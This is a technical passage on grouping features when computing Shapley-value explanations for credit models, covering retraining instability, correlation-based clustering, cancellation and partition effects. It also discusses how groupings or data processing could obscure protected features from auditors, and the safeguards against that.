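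Log-odds don't always solve the problem either. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate credit records in which utilisation raises the log-odds of default more for borrowers with an account at least 60 days overdue. This is an interaction between groups, but it involves only one late-payment column because the simulated file has running totals of accounts at least 30, 60 and 90 days overdue. It therefore doesn't make the summed and joint scores differ.

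Suppose the file used separate ranges, as Give Me Some Credit does. Two columns would then determine whether a borrower has an account at least 60 days overdue. Take a borrower with 100% utilisation, a baseline of 0% and one account 90 days overdue, and add an account that is 60 days overdue. The log-odds and the joint score of late payment both rise by 0.70. The summed score rises by only 0.53, because late payment's share of the interaction drops from a half to a third, as in the earlier refusal rule that required B together with A1 or A2. With running totals, the share would have stayed at a half, so the summed score again depends on the encoding.

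The summed score would fall only if the interaction were more than six times as large as the new account's own effect. In this simulation the interaction is 1.0 and would need to exceed 4.2. But a model might only check whether *any* account is at least 60 days overdue. The second account would then have no effect on the prediction, so the joint score would stay the same while the summed score fell by a sixth of the interaction. Tree ensembles can easily learn rules of this kind, so a lender that uses them can't rely on log-odds alone. Sudjianto and Burakov use both remedies when they explain refusals, working in log-odds and treating related fields as a single block.

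### A wrong score or a real interaction

Chen and colleagues consider it absurd for a worse record to reduce the score for late payment. An applicant who sees that score fall from 1.33 to 1.17 after two more missed payments would reasonably think that missing them had helped. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives the general principle behind this view. If we clearly know how scores should respond to some behaviour of a model, an explanation method's scores have to respond that way, and passing such tests is a reason to trust the method in cases where we don't know the answer.

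Every number in the sum is also defensible. The score of the late-payment count rose, as it should. The score of the amount overdue fell because the count alone is now enough to outweigh the credit rating. For the same reason, the rating protects the applicant less, and its score moved from −0.33 to −0.17. These are real changes in how the features interact, and the group Shapley value does not show them. It gives the credit rating 0.00 in both cases, although a rating of 2 would have outweighed either the two late payments or the overdue amount alone.

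*Can I Trust the Explanations?*, an earlier paper by *Why Groups Matter*'s first author, Dangxing Chen, questions whether even the single-feature requirement is always necessary. In its example, each serious delay adds 0.2 to an applicant's risk and each minor delay adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.3. An applicant with one of each reaches the maximum, and the natural scores are 0.2 for the serious delay and 0.1 for the minor one. With two of each, the risk is still 0.3. Four minor delays would also have reached the maximum, so the paper argues that each delay should count equally, which gives 0.15 to the serious delays and 0.15 to the minor ones. The score for serious delays therefore falls even though there are more of them. The same reasoning applies to a group total, because a characteristic's share of a capped output can shrink when other characteristics would have been enough to reach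 the cap.

Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about what the score is for. A developer studying how the model combines its inputs can use the individual scores, including the drop for the amount overdue. But the falling sum is misleading in an explanation that shows the applicant a single figure for late payment. The sum falls because the calculation includes orders in which the lender learns half of the late-payment record, then the credit rating, then the other half, while the applicant is asking about the effect of the whole record.

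If the applicant wants to know what the additional late payments did, the bank can use the applicant's earlier file as the baseline instead of a file of zeros. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* suggests this more direct method as a substitute for the single-feature requirement. In the first counterexample, only the number of late payments differs between the two files, so the explanation attributes the entire change to that feature. The change is 20 in log-odds and less than 0.01 percentage points in probability.

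## Groups built from correlation and from the model's own structure

The recoding and monotonicity tests both start from what a lender knows about its data. Other researchers use algorithms to look for groups, either in the data or in the model itself. Their main argument is that when two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one, and which one it relies on may change when the lender retrains it.

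### How retraining moves a score

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give a small example that carries over easily to credit cards. Suppose a model uses an applicant's card bills from two consecutive months, each measured in standard deviations from the average:

log-odds = (1 + a) × (first bill) + (1 − a) × (second bill).

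When a moves away from zero, an applicant's log-odds change by a × (first bill − second bill). Across applicants, this change has a standard deviation of a√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the bills. If ρ is 0.95 and a goes from 0 to 0.5, that standard deviation is 0.16, while the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2. If the bills were independent, the change would have a standard deviation of 0.71 against 1.41 for the log-odds, and a little training data would be enough to tell which weights fit better.

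An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both bills has log-odds of 2 whatever the value of a. With the average applicant as the baseline, the two bills score 1.5 and 0.5 when a is 0.5, and these scores swap when a is −0.5. Their joint score is 2 in both models.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings. A ranking of features is *faithful* if it agrees with the model's own scores, *stable* if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and *complete* if it orders every pair. No ranking can be all three if one trained model gives the first bill a higher score and another gives the second bill a higher score. A complete ranking has to put one bill first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

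The proof is a few lines long, and a computer has checked it. It depends on the premise that both models exist, which Caraker and colleagues argue for by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves their relationship with the outcome unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two scores exchanged. This argument also works for independent features, but correlation makes training more likely to produce lopsided models, because they are then nearly as accurate as balanced ones.

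### How lopsided boosted trees become

In an ensemble of boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. If the first tree splits on the first bill, it uses up most of the information the two bills share. Only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second bill's variance is then new. Caraker and colleagues derive from this that the first feature should score

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as much as the second, or about 10 times as much at a correlation of 0.95.

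The derivation assumes that a split captures all the shared information and that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The first assumption is far off. A single split records only whether a bill is above or below some value, which for normally distributed data captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. The second is rough too, since the score per split varied between features by 35% in one-split trees and by about 65% in deeper ones. When Caraker and colleagues counted splits in simulated models, the ratios were much smaller than the formula's at high correlations:

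| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but at a correlation of 0.95 it is four to eight times too high. It also omits the effect of depth, which matters more than correlation when correlations are moderate. The theorem about rankings still holds, because a ratio of 1.3 is enough to rank one feature above another.

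The lasso tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, so the ratio can be infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the differences between them largely average out.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked features by their average absolute Shapley value across many cases, and called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

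One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, so the 68% is little help in estimating how much of a typical explanation would change. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, because a pair whose true rate is exactly 10% crosses the threshold only 32% of the time with 20 models. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why nearly all the large datasets look unstable.

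The instability also needs a source of randomness. Each model in the survey trained on random samples of rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off, all 50 models in one test were identical. A bank that turned sampling off would still see changes when it trained on new data.

Their credit examples vary a lot:

| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | How often the order changed |
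|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated | Credit score, years in employment | 0.92 | 12% |
| Simulated | Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |
| German Credit | Type of job, owning a telephone | above 0.3 | 40% (five models) |
| Lending Club | Age, length of credit history | 0.86 | no instability found |

Caraker and colleagues warn in their introduction that income and the debt-to-income ratio can swap places "roughly half the time" at correlations of 0.7 to 0.85. In the simulation, the swap occurred 8% of the time at a correlation of 0.99. They explain the low figures by saying that two features must also be about equally important to swap. In the Lending Club data, age contributed three times as much as the length of the credit history, so a little noise could not reverse their order.

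Another simulation looked at individual applicants, which is closer to what a bank has to explain. It had five correlated income features (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated ones. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal changed depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. Grouping the income features would remove swaps between two kinds of income, but not between income and something else. The most common swap, between salary and bonus, affected 10.8% of the refused applicants, so grouping would help many applicants, though the published figures don't show how many in total.

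### Averaging over models instead of grouping

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness. They train perhaps 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's absolute scores across the models. They then divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96, because a difference that small can't be distinguished from noise. The bank's predictions don't change, because it still uses one model for decisions.

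How many models this takes depends on how close the features are. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, the number needed is about

2.71 × (noise / gap)²

where the gap is the true difference between two features' average scores and the noise is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast-cancer dataset, the gap is about 0.15 times the noise, so the formula asks for 120 models. A single model got a different order 45% of the time, and averages of 25 models still did so 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no changes at all with 50 models. They had only 50 models to draw from, however, so every average of 50 was presumably the same average. The formula itself predicts a wrong order about 14% of the time at that size. In the simulation with refused applicants, they report that averaging made every main reason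 stable, but an average over all 25 models can likewise give each applicant only one answer.

Averaging also doesn't solve the problem of divided scores. In the earlier example, three copies of a late-payment count together add 0.6 to the log-odds, and utilisation adds 0.4. If each trained model uses one copy, chosen at random, the averaged score is 0.2 for each copy. These scores are stable and accurate, but utilisation still ranks first in every averaged explanation, even though late payment matters more.

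Someone therefore has to combine the tied features. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each correlated group, with a warning that the order within the group is arbitrary. But their averages use absolute values, which can inflate such a total. In the earlier example with mixed weights, the copies scored 0.9, −0.3 and 0. These scores sum to 0.6, but their absolute values sum to 1.2. It is safer to compute a joint score for the group in each model and take absolute values afterwards.

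If a bank puts the features in one group, it may not need to average explanations over 25 models. The explanation then leaves out the order of features within the group, as a tie would, but it still describes the model that made the decision. An average over 25 models describes what models of this kind tend to learn, which may suit a scientist looking for risk factors. An applicant refused by one of those models has a stronger claim to an explanation of that model.

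### Finding clusters of dependent features

Using groups this way requires deciding which features are dependent. The simplest rule is a cut-off on the correlation. Caraker and colleagues suggest 0.5 but lowered it to 0.3 for the German Credit data.

Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship, so Miroshnikov and colleagues use the *maximal information coefficient* instead. For each grid drawn over a scatter plot of two features, they calculate the *mutual information*, which is how much knowing a point's column reduces uncertainty about its row. They divide this by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The coefficient is the highest result found across grids. It is 0 if the features are independent and can't exceed 1. Stretching the scale of a feature, for example by taking logarithms of income, doesn't change the coefficient.

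The features are then clustered as follows:

1. Define the distance between two features as 1 minus their coefficient.
2. Start with every feature in a cluster of its own.
3. Merge the two closest clusters, using the average distance between their members.
4. Repeat until one cluster is left, keeping a record of the distance at each merger.
5. Choose a cut-off, and undo all the mergers that happened at a greater distance.

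Miroshnikov and colleagues tried this on seven artificial features. Four were a number and noisy versions of its square, sine and half. The fifth was unrelated to the rest, and the last two were the coordinates of points near a circle. With a cut-off of 0.7, the method found exactly these three groups. With correlation instead of the coefficient and the same cut-off, it joined only the number and its half.

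The example was designed so that correlation would miss the patterns, since a circle and a square have strong patterns but no overall slope. The two methods' groupings may differ less for credit features, because more of one kind of trouble usually goes with more of another. The cut-off was also easy to choose because the right answer was known and the clusters were far apart. In real data, clusters often merge at gradually increasing distances, so the number of groups depends on a cut-off that the data don't determine.

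### When group scores are stable

Models that make almost identical predictions can have very different marginal scores, and the two card bills are a mild example. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the difference may have no limit. Two models can agree on every real applicant and still disagree on the unrealistic files that the marginal value function creates by mixing different people's values.

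Here is a version of one of their examples. A file has running totals for payments at least 30 days late and at least 90 days late. Suppose a model has learned a useless extra rule, which adds 1 to the log-odds if someone has a payment 90 days late but none 30 days late. No such person can exist, so the rule never affects a prediction. Now explain the log-odds of an applicant with one very late payment, when 80% of borrowers have no late payments at all:

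- With neither total known, the rule adds 0 on average.
- With only the 90-day total known, it adds 0.8, because 80% of the values filled in for the 30-day total are zero.
- With only the 30-day total known, it adds 0.
- With both known, it adds 0.

This rule gives the 90-day total a score of 0.4 and the 30-day total a score of −0.4. If the model had learned to add 100 instead of 1, the scores would be 40 and −40, but every prediction would be the same. A joint score for the two totals is 0 in either case, because they always come from the same person.

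Miroshnikov and colleagues prove in general that if the groups are statistically independent of each other, two models whose predictions are close on average also have group Shapley values that are close on average, even under the marginal value function. With independent groups, a mixed file that combines one person's late-payment record with another person's income is as plausible as any real file, so two models that agree on real applicants will also agree on it.

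The same guarantee applies to the sum of a group's Owen values but not to the individual values, because computing those means splitting up the group again. In the example, the individual values would still be 0.4 and −0.4.

It doesn't cover summed Shapley values either. Suppose the two late-payment columns are always equal in the earlier rule, which refuses applicants who have both late-payment columns and high utilisation. A retrained model could drop one of the columns without changing any decision. With a clean record as the baseline, late payment's summed score would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, while its joint score would stay at 1/2. Summed scores can also differ between value functions when the groups are independent. In one of Miroshnikov and colleagues' examples, a model multiplies two independent features, and a third feature, which the model doesn't use, is correlated with the first.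 If the first two features are both 1 and the expected value of the first given the third is 0.9, the correlated pair gets a total of 0.5 under the marginal value function and 0.35 under the conditional one.

Few groups in a credit file will be fully independent. For example, people with low incomes may pay late more often. When groups are dependent, the guarantee holds only approximately, and Miroshnikov and colleagues show that it gets weaker as the partition gets finer, because the model has to run on more kinds of mixed file.

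Conditional scores are stable even without groups. For the two card bills at a correlation of 0.95, the formula from the first section gives scores of 1.03 and 0.98 when the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and 0.98 and 1.03 when the weights are swapped. The scores hardly change, but their ranking reverses. This helps to reconcile Miroshnikov and colleagues' result with Caraker and colleagues' claim that switching to conditional scores does not fix unstable rankings when two features have equal effects. Caraker and colleagues' theorem is about the order of the scores, however small the difference. Their experiments on this point are weaker evidence because they used a software setting that, as they say, doesn't compute true conditional scores. A bank that shows applicants only a ranked list should worry more about such reversals than one that also shows the scores.

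### Features that the model cannot separate

A group can also come from the model's structure. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, put features together when the model can't be written as a sum of separate functions of them. For example, let the log-odds of default be

(recent inquiries) + 2 × (late payment) × (high utilisation)

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant with all three has log-odds of 2 + 1 = 3. With a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. But removing the inquiries would lower the log-odds by 1, and removing either of the others would lower them by 2. Sivill and Flach would give inquiries a score of 1 and the inseparable pair a joint score of 2.

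To find such sets without trying every combination, they adapt an algorithm from the optimisation literature. It compares two sets of features, A and B, by checking whether

| v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) | > ε

where v is the change from the baseline output and ε is a small threshold. Starting with inquiries as A and all the other features as B, the difference is zero, so inquiries are a group of their own. Next, the algorithm compares late payment with everything that remains. This time there is a difference, so it splits the remaining features in half and tests each half, and keeps splitting until it finds that utilisation is responsible. Utilisation joins late payment, and the enlarged group goes through the same test. The number of tests grows only roughly as n log n for n features.

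Once the groups are found, they are easy to score. No group interacts with another, so each group A adds the same amount whatever order the groups are added in, and its group Shapley value is v(A). Under a baseline value function, the individual scores in a group also sum to the group's score, as 1 + 1 = 2 in the example.

Sivill and Flach report that their method made no errors on three artificial models, while Shapley values had average errors between 0.3 and 1.1. The comparison favors their method because they counted a group's full value as the correct score for each member, which Shapley values can't match because they divide that value among the members. The experiment does show that the algorithm found the right groups in all three models.

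Sivill and Flach discuss two other limits of the method. Under the conditional value function, dependence between features also counts as interaction, and the groups then varied a lot with ε. If every feature interacts with every other, the method puts them all in one group.

That second limit is serious in credit scoring. Features in an ordinary logistic regression interact in probabilities but not in log-odds, so a strict test would leave every feature on its own if applied to log-odds and put them all in one useless group if applied to probabilities. A higher ε would give groupings in between, but they would depend on the threshold chosen.

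Even when the method gives a useful number of groups, they may not match the applicant's idea of a reason. In the example, the method groups late payment with utilisation. This shows a developer that neither feature has any effect without the other, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix would probably prefer to see them separately.

### Where dependence and meaning disagree

In a technical report of February 2021, Jullum and colleagues, who developed groupShapley, suggest grouping features either by type or by dependence. They say there is no gold standard and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, from later that year, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas favour grouping by meaning over dependence. They grant that dependence-based groups are easier to study in theory, because they don't rely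 on the details of an application, but object that the method produces "groupings without practical meaning that are difficult to learn from".

Grouping by meaning can be practical even for a model with thousands of features if other people have already sorted them. In one example, Jullum and colleagues explained a model that predicts bowel disease from the activity of 22,283 genes. They used a published catalogue that sorts genes into 50 sets, and left out the genes that were in none of them.

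A dependence-based group can hide which of its features raised a score. Caraker and colleagues, for example, recommend describing income and the debt-to-income ratio as "interchangeable key risk drivers". Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds for each standard deviation by which income is below average, and 1 for each standard deviation by which the debt ratio is above average. One applicant has an income two standard deviations below average and an average debt ratio. Another has an average income and a debt ratio two standard deviations above average. Both get a joint score of 2, which doesn't show whether the problem is low income or high debt.

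For these two applicants, the features are not interchangeable in the model either. If retraining changes the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, the first applicant's log-odds rise from 2 to 3 and the second's fall from 2 to 1. Credit can move between correlated features without changing the prediction only when an applicant has similar values on both. When the values differ, new weights can change the decision too, and separate scores correctly show which feature the current model used.

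The recoding test still gives an argument for a joint score, because the debt ratio has income as its denominator. That argument would be just as strong if the correlation were zero. A bank can check for instability directly by retraining the model a few times. A high correlation is a reason to run this check but a poor substitute for it, since a correlation of 0.98 between income and credit score caused no changes of order in the simulated credit data.

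Features with a low correlation can also need grouping. Suppose the counts of payments 30 to 59 days late and 90 or more days late have a correlation of only 0.2, perhaps because some people are often a little late and others miss payments altogether after losing a job. Each count adds 0.3 to an applicant's log-odds, and utilisation adds 0.4. Retraining would barely change these scores, and utilisation would come first nearly every time, so a test for instability would find nothing wrong. But the two late-payment counts together add 0.6, more than utilisation, and a list of three separate scores would hide this after each retraining.

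No cut-off can group the late-payment counts and still keep income and the debt ratio apart. If income and the debt ratio have a correlation of 0.8 and the late-payment counts have a correlation of 0.2, clustering by correlation merges the first pair at a distance of 0.2 and the second at 0.8. Any cut-off high enough to join the late-payment counts therefore also joins income and the debt ratio.

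Miroshnikov and colleagues' theory works with any tree of nested groups, and they mention that the distances in the tree could represent dependence, meaning or a mixture of the two. A bank could then place the late-payment counts close together regardless of their correlation. It would have to choose that distance itself, because no statistic computed from the file shows that both columns describe late payment.

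## Groups that mislead

No statistic determines which features belong together, so someone has to choose the groups. A poor choice can mislead as badly as splitting one characteristic across several features, and a dishonest choice can hide something. The scores below are in log-odds unless otherwise stated.

### Scores that cancel

Suppose an applicant's late payments add 0.5 to the log-odds of default, a 20-year credit history subtracts 0.5, and high utilisation adds 0.2. If the bank groups the first two features as "credit history", the group scores 0 and the explanation shows utilisation as the main reason for the estimate. But a clean payment record would have lowered the log-odds by 0.5, while baseline utilisation would have lowered them by only 0.2.

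Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of cancellation in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*. A generalized additive model adds up a separate function of each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. Bosschieter and colleagues measure a feature's importance by its average absolute contribution across the training data. For a group, they add up the members' contributions for each person, take the absolute value, and average over people. Opposite contributions can therefore cancel within one person but not between people.

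One test of the measure used a million artificial cases with two features, x and z, each between 0 and 10. The outcome was "yes" whenever x was larger than z, so x pushed the prediction up and z pushed it down. When x and z were independent, the group containing both was slightly more important than either feature alone, but far less important than the sum of the two. When z differed from x by a random amount of up to 2, the group became less important than either feature alone. As the correlation approached one, the group's importance fell toward zero, because x and z were nearly equal in every case and their contributions nearly cancelled.

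The zero describes the model correctly. The model's only inputs were x and z, so a group importance near zero means that it gave almost everyone the same log-odds. But x and z determined the outcome exactly as long as they differed at all. In one version they differed by only 0.1, and the model learned almost nothing from them. Bosschieter and colleagues suspect that their software, which sorts each feature's values into 256 ranges by default, was too coarse for such a small gap. With 4,096 ranges, the model recovered more of the pattern. Anyone who took the zero to mean that x and z carry no information would have discarded the features that determined the outcome.

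The paper's real-life example is a disease of old age. Age raises the risk, medication lowers it, and older patients tend to take more medication. A joint score near zero for age and medication may describe a patient's net risk well, but relying on it would be dangerous for a doctor deciding whether to stop the medication.

A joint score of 0 can be correct, as it was for the two running totals in the previous section, which scored 0.4 and −0.4 only because of a rule that could never apply to a real person. Late payments and a long credit history are different, because many real applicants have one without the other. If real applicants can have one feature's effect without the other's, the explanation should show both effects.

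Some methods prevent cancellation by ignoring signs. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing which features a medical model should use, scores a group by the mean of its members' average absolute Shapley values. If the contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 were typical, the group would score 0.5 instead of 0. But three copies of a late-payment count that score 0.2 each would get 0.2 as a group, not 0.6, so this kind of average understates a characteristic whose credit is divided among several features. Summing the absolute values instead can exaggerate a group's contribution, as it did for the copies with mixed weights. For a single applicant, it is simpler to show the joint score with its positive and negative parts, such as 0 from +0.5 and −0.5.

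### Large scores that name no cause

Another applicant's late payments add 0.6, utilisation adds 0.4, recent inquiries add 0.3 and a low income adds 0.3. If the bank groups the last three as "financial profile", that group scores 1.0 and ranks above late payments, which would come first if all four were scored separately. The applicant can't tell from the group's name whether to pay down a card, stop applying for loans or find a better-paid job, and a lender may not be allowed to give such a vague reason.

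Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score high either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. Suppose that in one model, high utilisation and recent inquiries each add 0.5 to the log-odds. In a second model, they add 1 if the applicant has both and nothing otherwise. For an applicant with both, the group scores 1 in either model. But if that applicant got rid of the high utilisation, the log-odds would fall by 0.5 in the first model and by 1 in the second. The members' Owen values are 0.5 each in both models, so they don't distinguish the two cases either.

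Joining unrelated features also makes a group look important through size alone. Bosschieter and colleagues write that a larger group gets no artificial advantage under their measure, because each feature's contributions are centred on zero. This is true of features with no effect. But if nine independent features have equal effects, the group will be about three times as important as any one of them, because the typical size of a sum of independent contributions grows with the square root of their number. If the nine contributions rise and fall together, the group will be nine times as important.

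Bosschieter and colleagues trained a model on 105,336 patients to predict death within 90 days of a hip replacement, and grouped measures of the patient's neighbourhood. The group's importance was about eight times that of race. It contained at least eight measures, including median income, walkability and the shares of residents who live alone, were born abroad or have no health insurance. The researchers note that such measures tend to be highly correlated, so each one could matter about as much as race and the group's importance would still be eight times as high.

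The result supports the paper's main point, that several weak scores can hide a strong joint signal. But a hospital could not use the result to decide between arranging home visits for people who live alone and helping people get insurance.

### Grouping one characteristic but not another

Suppose late payment adds 0.6 in total, divided equally among three columns. Debt adds 0.9 in total, also divided among three columns: card balances, loan balances and monthly repayments.

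| | No groups | Only late payment grouped | Both grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debt | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Highest score | Each debt column | Late payment | Debt |

Debt matters more than late payment in this model, and it ranks first in both the fully grouped and the ungrouped explanations. Grouping only the late-payment features moves late payment ahead of debt. A bank that groups the features of one characteristic but not those of another can therefore get a worse ranking than if it had grouped none.

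This can easily happen by accident when a dataset has categorical features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on census data whose 12 features became 106 columns after one-hot encoding. Occupation alone took up 15 columns, so a ranking of columns would have compared one score for age with 15 partial scores for occupation. Patel computed the explanations for the 12 original features instead. Patel also deleted a column that repeated each person's education as a number, because it would have split education across two features and distorted the rankings.

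The same problem affects Hwang and colleagues' finding that age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking after they retrained their model. Their dataset had only eight features, so the ranking must have counted each category's column separately. Age could have dropped that far by falling behind the columns of one or two features.

The hip-replacement study has a milder version of the problem because it compares a group of neighbourhood measures with race, sex and age individually. Bosschieter and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the group also ranks above age and sex combined.

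### How regrouping other features changes a score

A group's score can change even if its own members stay the same. In the next example, an applicant has a record of late payment, high utilisation and several recent inquiries. The table shows how far the known features raise the estimated probability of default above the baseline, in percentage points.

| Known features | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
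| Late payment | 10 |
| Utilisation | 4 |
| Inquiries | 2 |
| Late payment and utilisation | 20 |
| Late payment and inquiries | 16 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 8 |
| All three | 40 |

Late payment is a group by itself throughout, however many columns it has. The bank can either score utilisation and inquiries separately or group them as "current borrowing":

| Partition | Late payment | Utilisation | Inquiries |
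|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| Utilisation and inquiries grouped | 21 | 19 jointly | 19 jointly |

Merging utilisation and inquiries into one group changes which features appear to matter more. With three groups, utilisation and inquiries add up to 21 points, against 19 for late payment. Merging them lowers their total to 19 and raises late payment to 21, even though the decision was only about the other features.

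Both scores are correct. They differ because the partition determines which situations are averaged. With two groups, late payment comes either first, adding 10 points, or last, adding 32, so its score is the average, 21. With three groups, it also comes between the other two in a third of the orders, where it adds 16 points after utilisation or 14 after inquiries. These smaller additions lower the average to 19.

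Comparing scores across partitions can therefore reverse a trend. Suppose the applicant misses another payment, which adds 1 point whatever else is known and so raises the late-payment score by 1 under either partition. If the bank has meanwhile split "current borrowing" into two groups, the applicant will instead see the late-payment score fall from 21 to 20. The earlier guarantee that a worse record can't lower the joint score holds only while the partition stays the same. Naudot and colleagues give the general rule that changing the partition creates a new game, so scores should be compared only within one partition.

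The formula for splitting a characteristic also gives the size of the change. Utilisation and inquiries add 2 points more together than separately when late payment is unknown, and 14 points more when it is known. Splitting the pair raises its total by (14 − 2)/6 = 2 points and lowers late payment's by the same amount. The totals can change only if all three features interact. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) reports a matching result for importance scores: joint and summed scores differ only because of such higher-order interactions.

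A group's score doesn't depend on how the other features are grouped if the groups are independent and their effects add up, because the formula that Jullum and colleagues derived for that case involves only the group's own features. For example, a bank that explains a logistic regression in log-odds with a fixed baseline can regroup other features without changing the score for late payment.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, studied the same weakness in methods that value training data. Their groups are sets of training examples, not features, and each set may belong to a different provider. A provider's score can fall when others divide their data into smaller sets, even if its own data stay the same. Lee and colleagues call dividing data deliberately to exploit this a *shell company attack*. They prove that dividing a dataset raises its provider's total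 score on average when the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does in machine learning.

In one experiment, an image generator was trained on 30 logo images from each of four brands, and royalties were divided according to group Shapley values. When Google's and Sprite's images were each split into sets of 20 and 10, both brands' total shares rose. For images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", both then received more than Vodafone.

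Lee and colleagues divided data on 442 diabetes patients into groups in seven ways, using sex, age and body mass index, and measured how much each group helped a model predict the progress of the disease. They then added up the group scores for each age category. Young, middle-aged and old patients each came first under at least one of the seven divisions. When the researchers instead summed the Shapley values of individual patients, the young always came first.

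Their remedy is to require *faithfulness*, meaning that a group's score must not depend on how the rest of the data are grouped. They prove that only the sum of individual Shapley values meets this requirement together with four standard ones. Earlier sections described this summed attribution as unreliable for features because it depends on which columns the bank uses.

If a score divides the whole output among the groups and treats interchangeable groups alike, it must either change when other features are regrouped or depend on how many features each group contains. Suppose a bank refuses applicants only if they have late payments, high utilisation and recent inquiries together. A score computed only from whole groups gives late payments 1/3 when each feature is its own group, and 1/2 when the other two features are grouped together. To keep the score for late payments the same, the method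 has to account for the number of features in the other group. Lee and colleagues allow this dependence on group size, because their symmetry requirement applies only to groups of equal size.

This is a sensible choice for training data, where one patient or one image is a natural unit. It makes more sense for a bank to score whole groups and keep the partition fixed, because a column in a credit file isn't a natural unit. Summing also doesn't fully protect data markets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still take value from others by copying their best examples, and Burnat and Davidson observe that faithfulness protects only against dividing the same data differently.

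### Hiding a protected feature

A company might want to hide that its model relies on age or race. Hwang and colleagues tested how far a company could hide this by changing the data used to compute the explanation. They trained two boosted-tree models on 2018 census data from Virginia, one to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the other to predict whether a person has public health insurance. In their scenario, the company keeps the trained model fixed and gives an auditor a processed copy of the data. The auditor can compute SHAP scores but can't see the original values.

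The company sorts age into ranges to hide it. Hwang and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the boundaries that pushed age furthest down the ranking. They also required the explanations to keep a minimum *fidelity*, meaning the share of people whose scores still add up to the model's original decision. These boundaries usually hid age better than equal-width ranges did. On the income data, fidelity was 89% with two ranges and about 95% with seven. The model was fixed in the earlier example of a fall from first place to fifth, but not in the one with a move of up to 20 places.

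The company hides race by merging categories. In the health-insurance data, one category combined White and Black people, and another combined Asian people and everyone else. This brought the importance of race close to zero, with a fidelity of 98%. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that the merger weakened it.

These experiments show that an explanation depends on how the data represent a person. For KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, Patel proves that sorting ages into ranges before they enter a fixed model gives exactly the same scores as explaining the unchanged model after changing the ages of the person and the comparison group in the same way. With three ranges of equal width, Patel's model treated everyone under about 41 as 29 years old, so the scores correctly explained the prediction for a slightly different person.

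Patel also found much smaller effects on rankings than Hwang and colleagues did. Across 120 people and six ways of dividing age into ranges, the three most important features usually stayed the same, although the typical change in age's score was between 2.4 and 59 times as large as the change from running KernelSHAP again. Patel used a different model and standard ranges, and ranked whole features, whereas Hwang and colleagues searched for ranges that would hide age. Hwang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of what a determined company could do than of what routine data preparation does.

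Neither study tested feature grouping. Hwang and colleagues already added up the scores of all the race columns, so race had a single score before and after the merger. The merger changed the information that reached the model. Grouping features in an explanation doesn't change that information, so it can't hide a protected feature in the same way.

Grouping can hide a feature's effect by cancellation or mixture. Suppose an applicant's young age adds 0.5 and a spotless credit history subtracts 0.4. A bank that groups them as "financial maturity" would report a score of 0.1. The scores would still add up exactly to the prediction for every applicant, so a fidelity check would not detect this. The census experiments do not measure how often a bank could find a feature that offsets age in this way.

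### Safeguards against convenient groups

There are 115,975 ways to partition the ten features of the Give Me Some Credit data into groups. A bank that chooses the groups after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding a partition that suits it. Patel guarded against a similar temptation by writing every setting, measure and threshold into a file before examining the final results. A bank can likewise record its partition in advance and apply it to every applicant. If it later changes the groups, it can recompute old explanations before comparing them with new ones.

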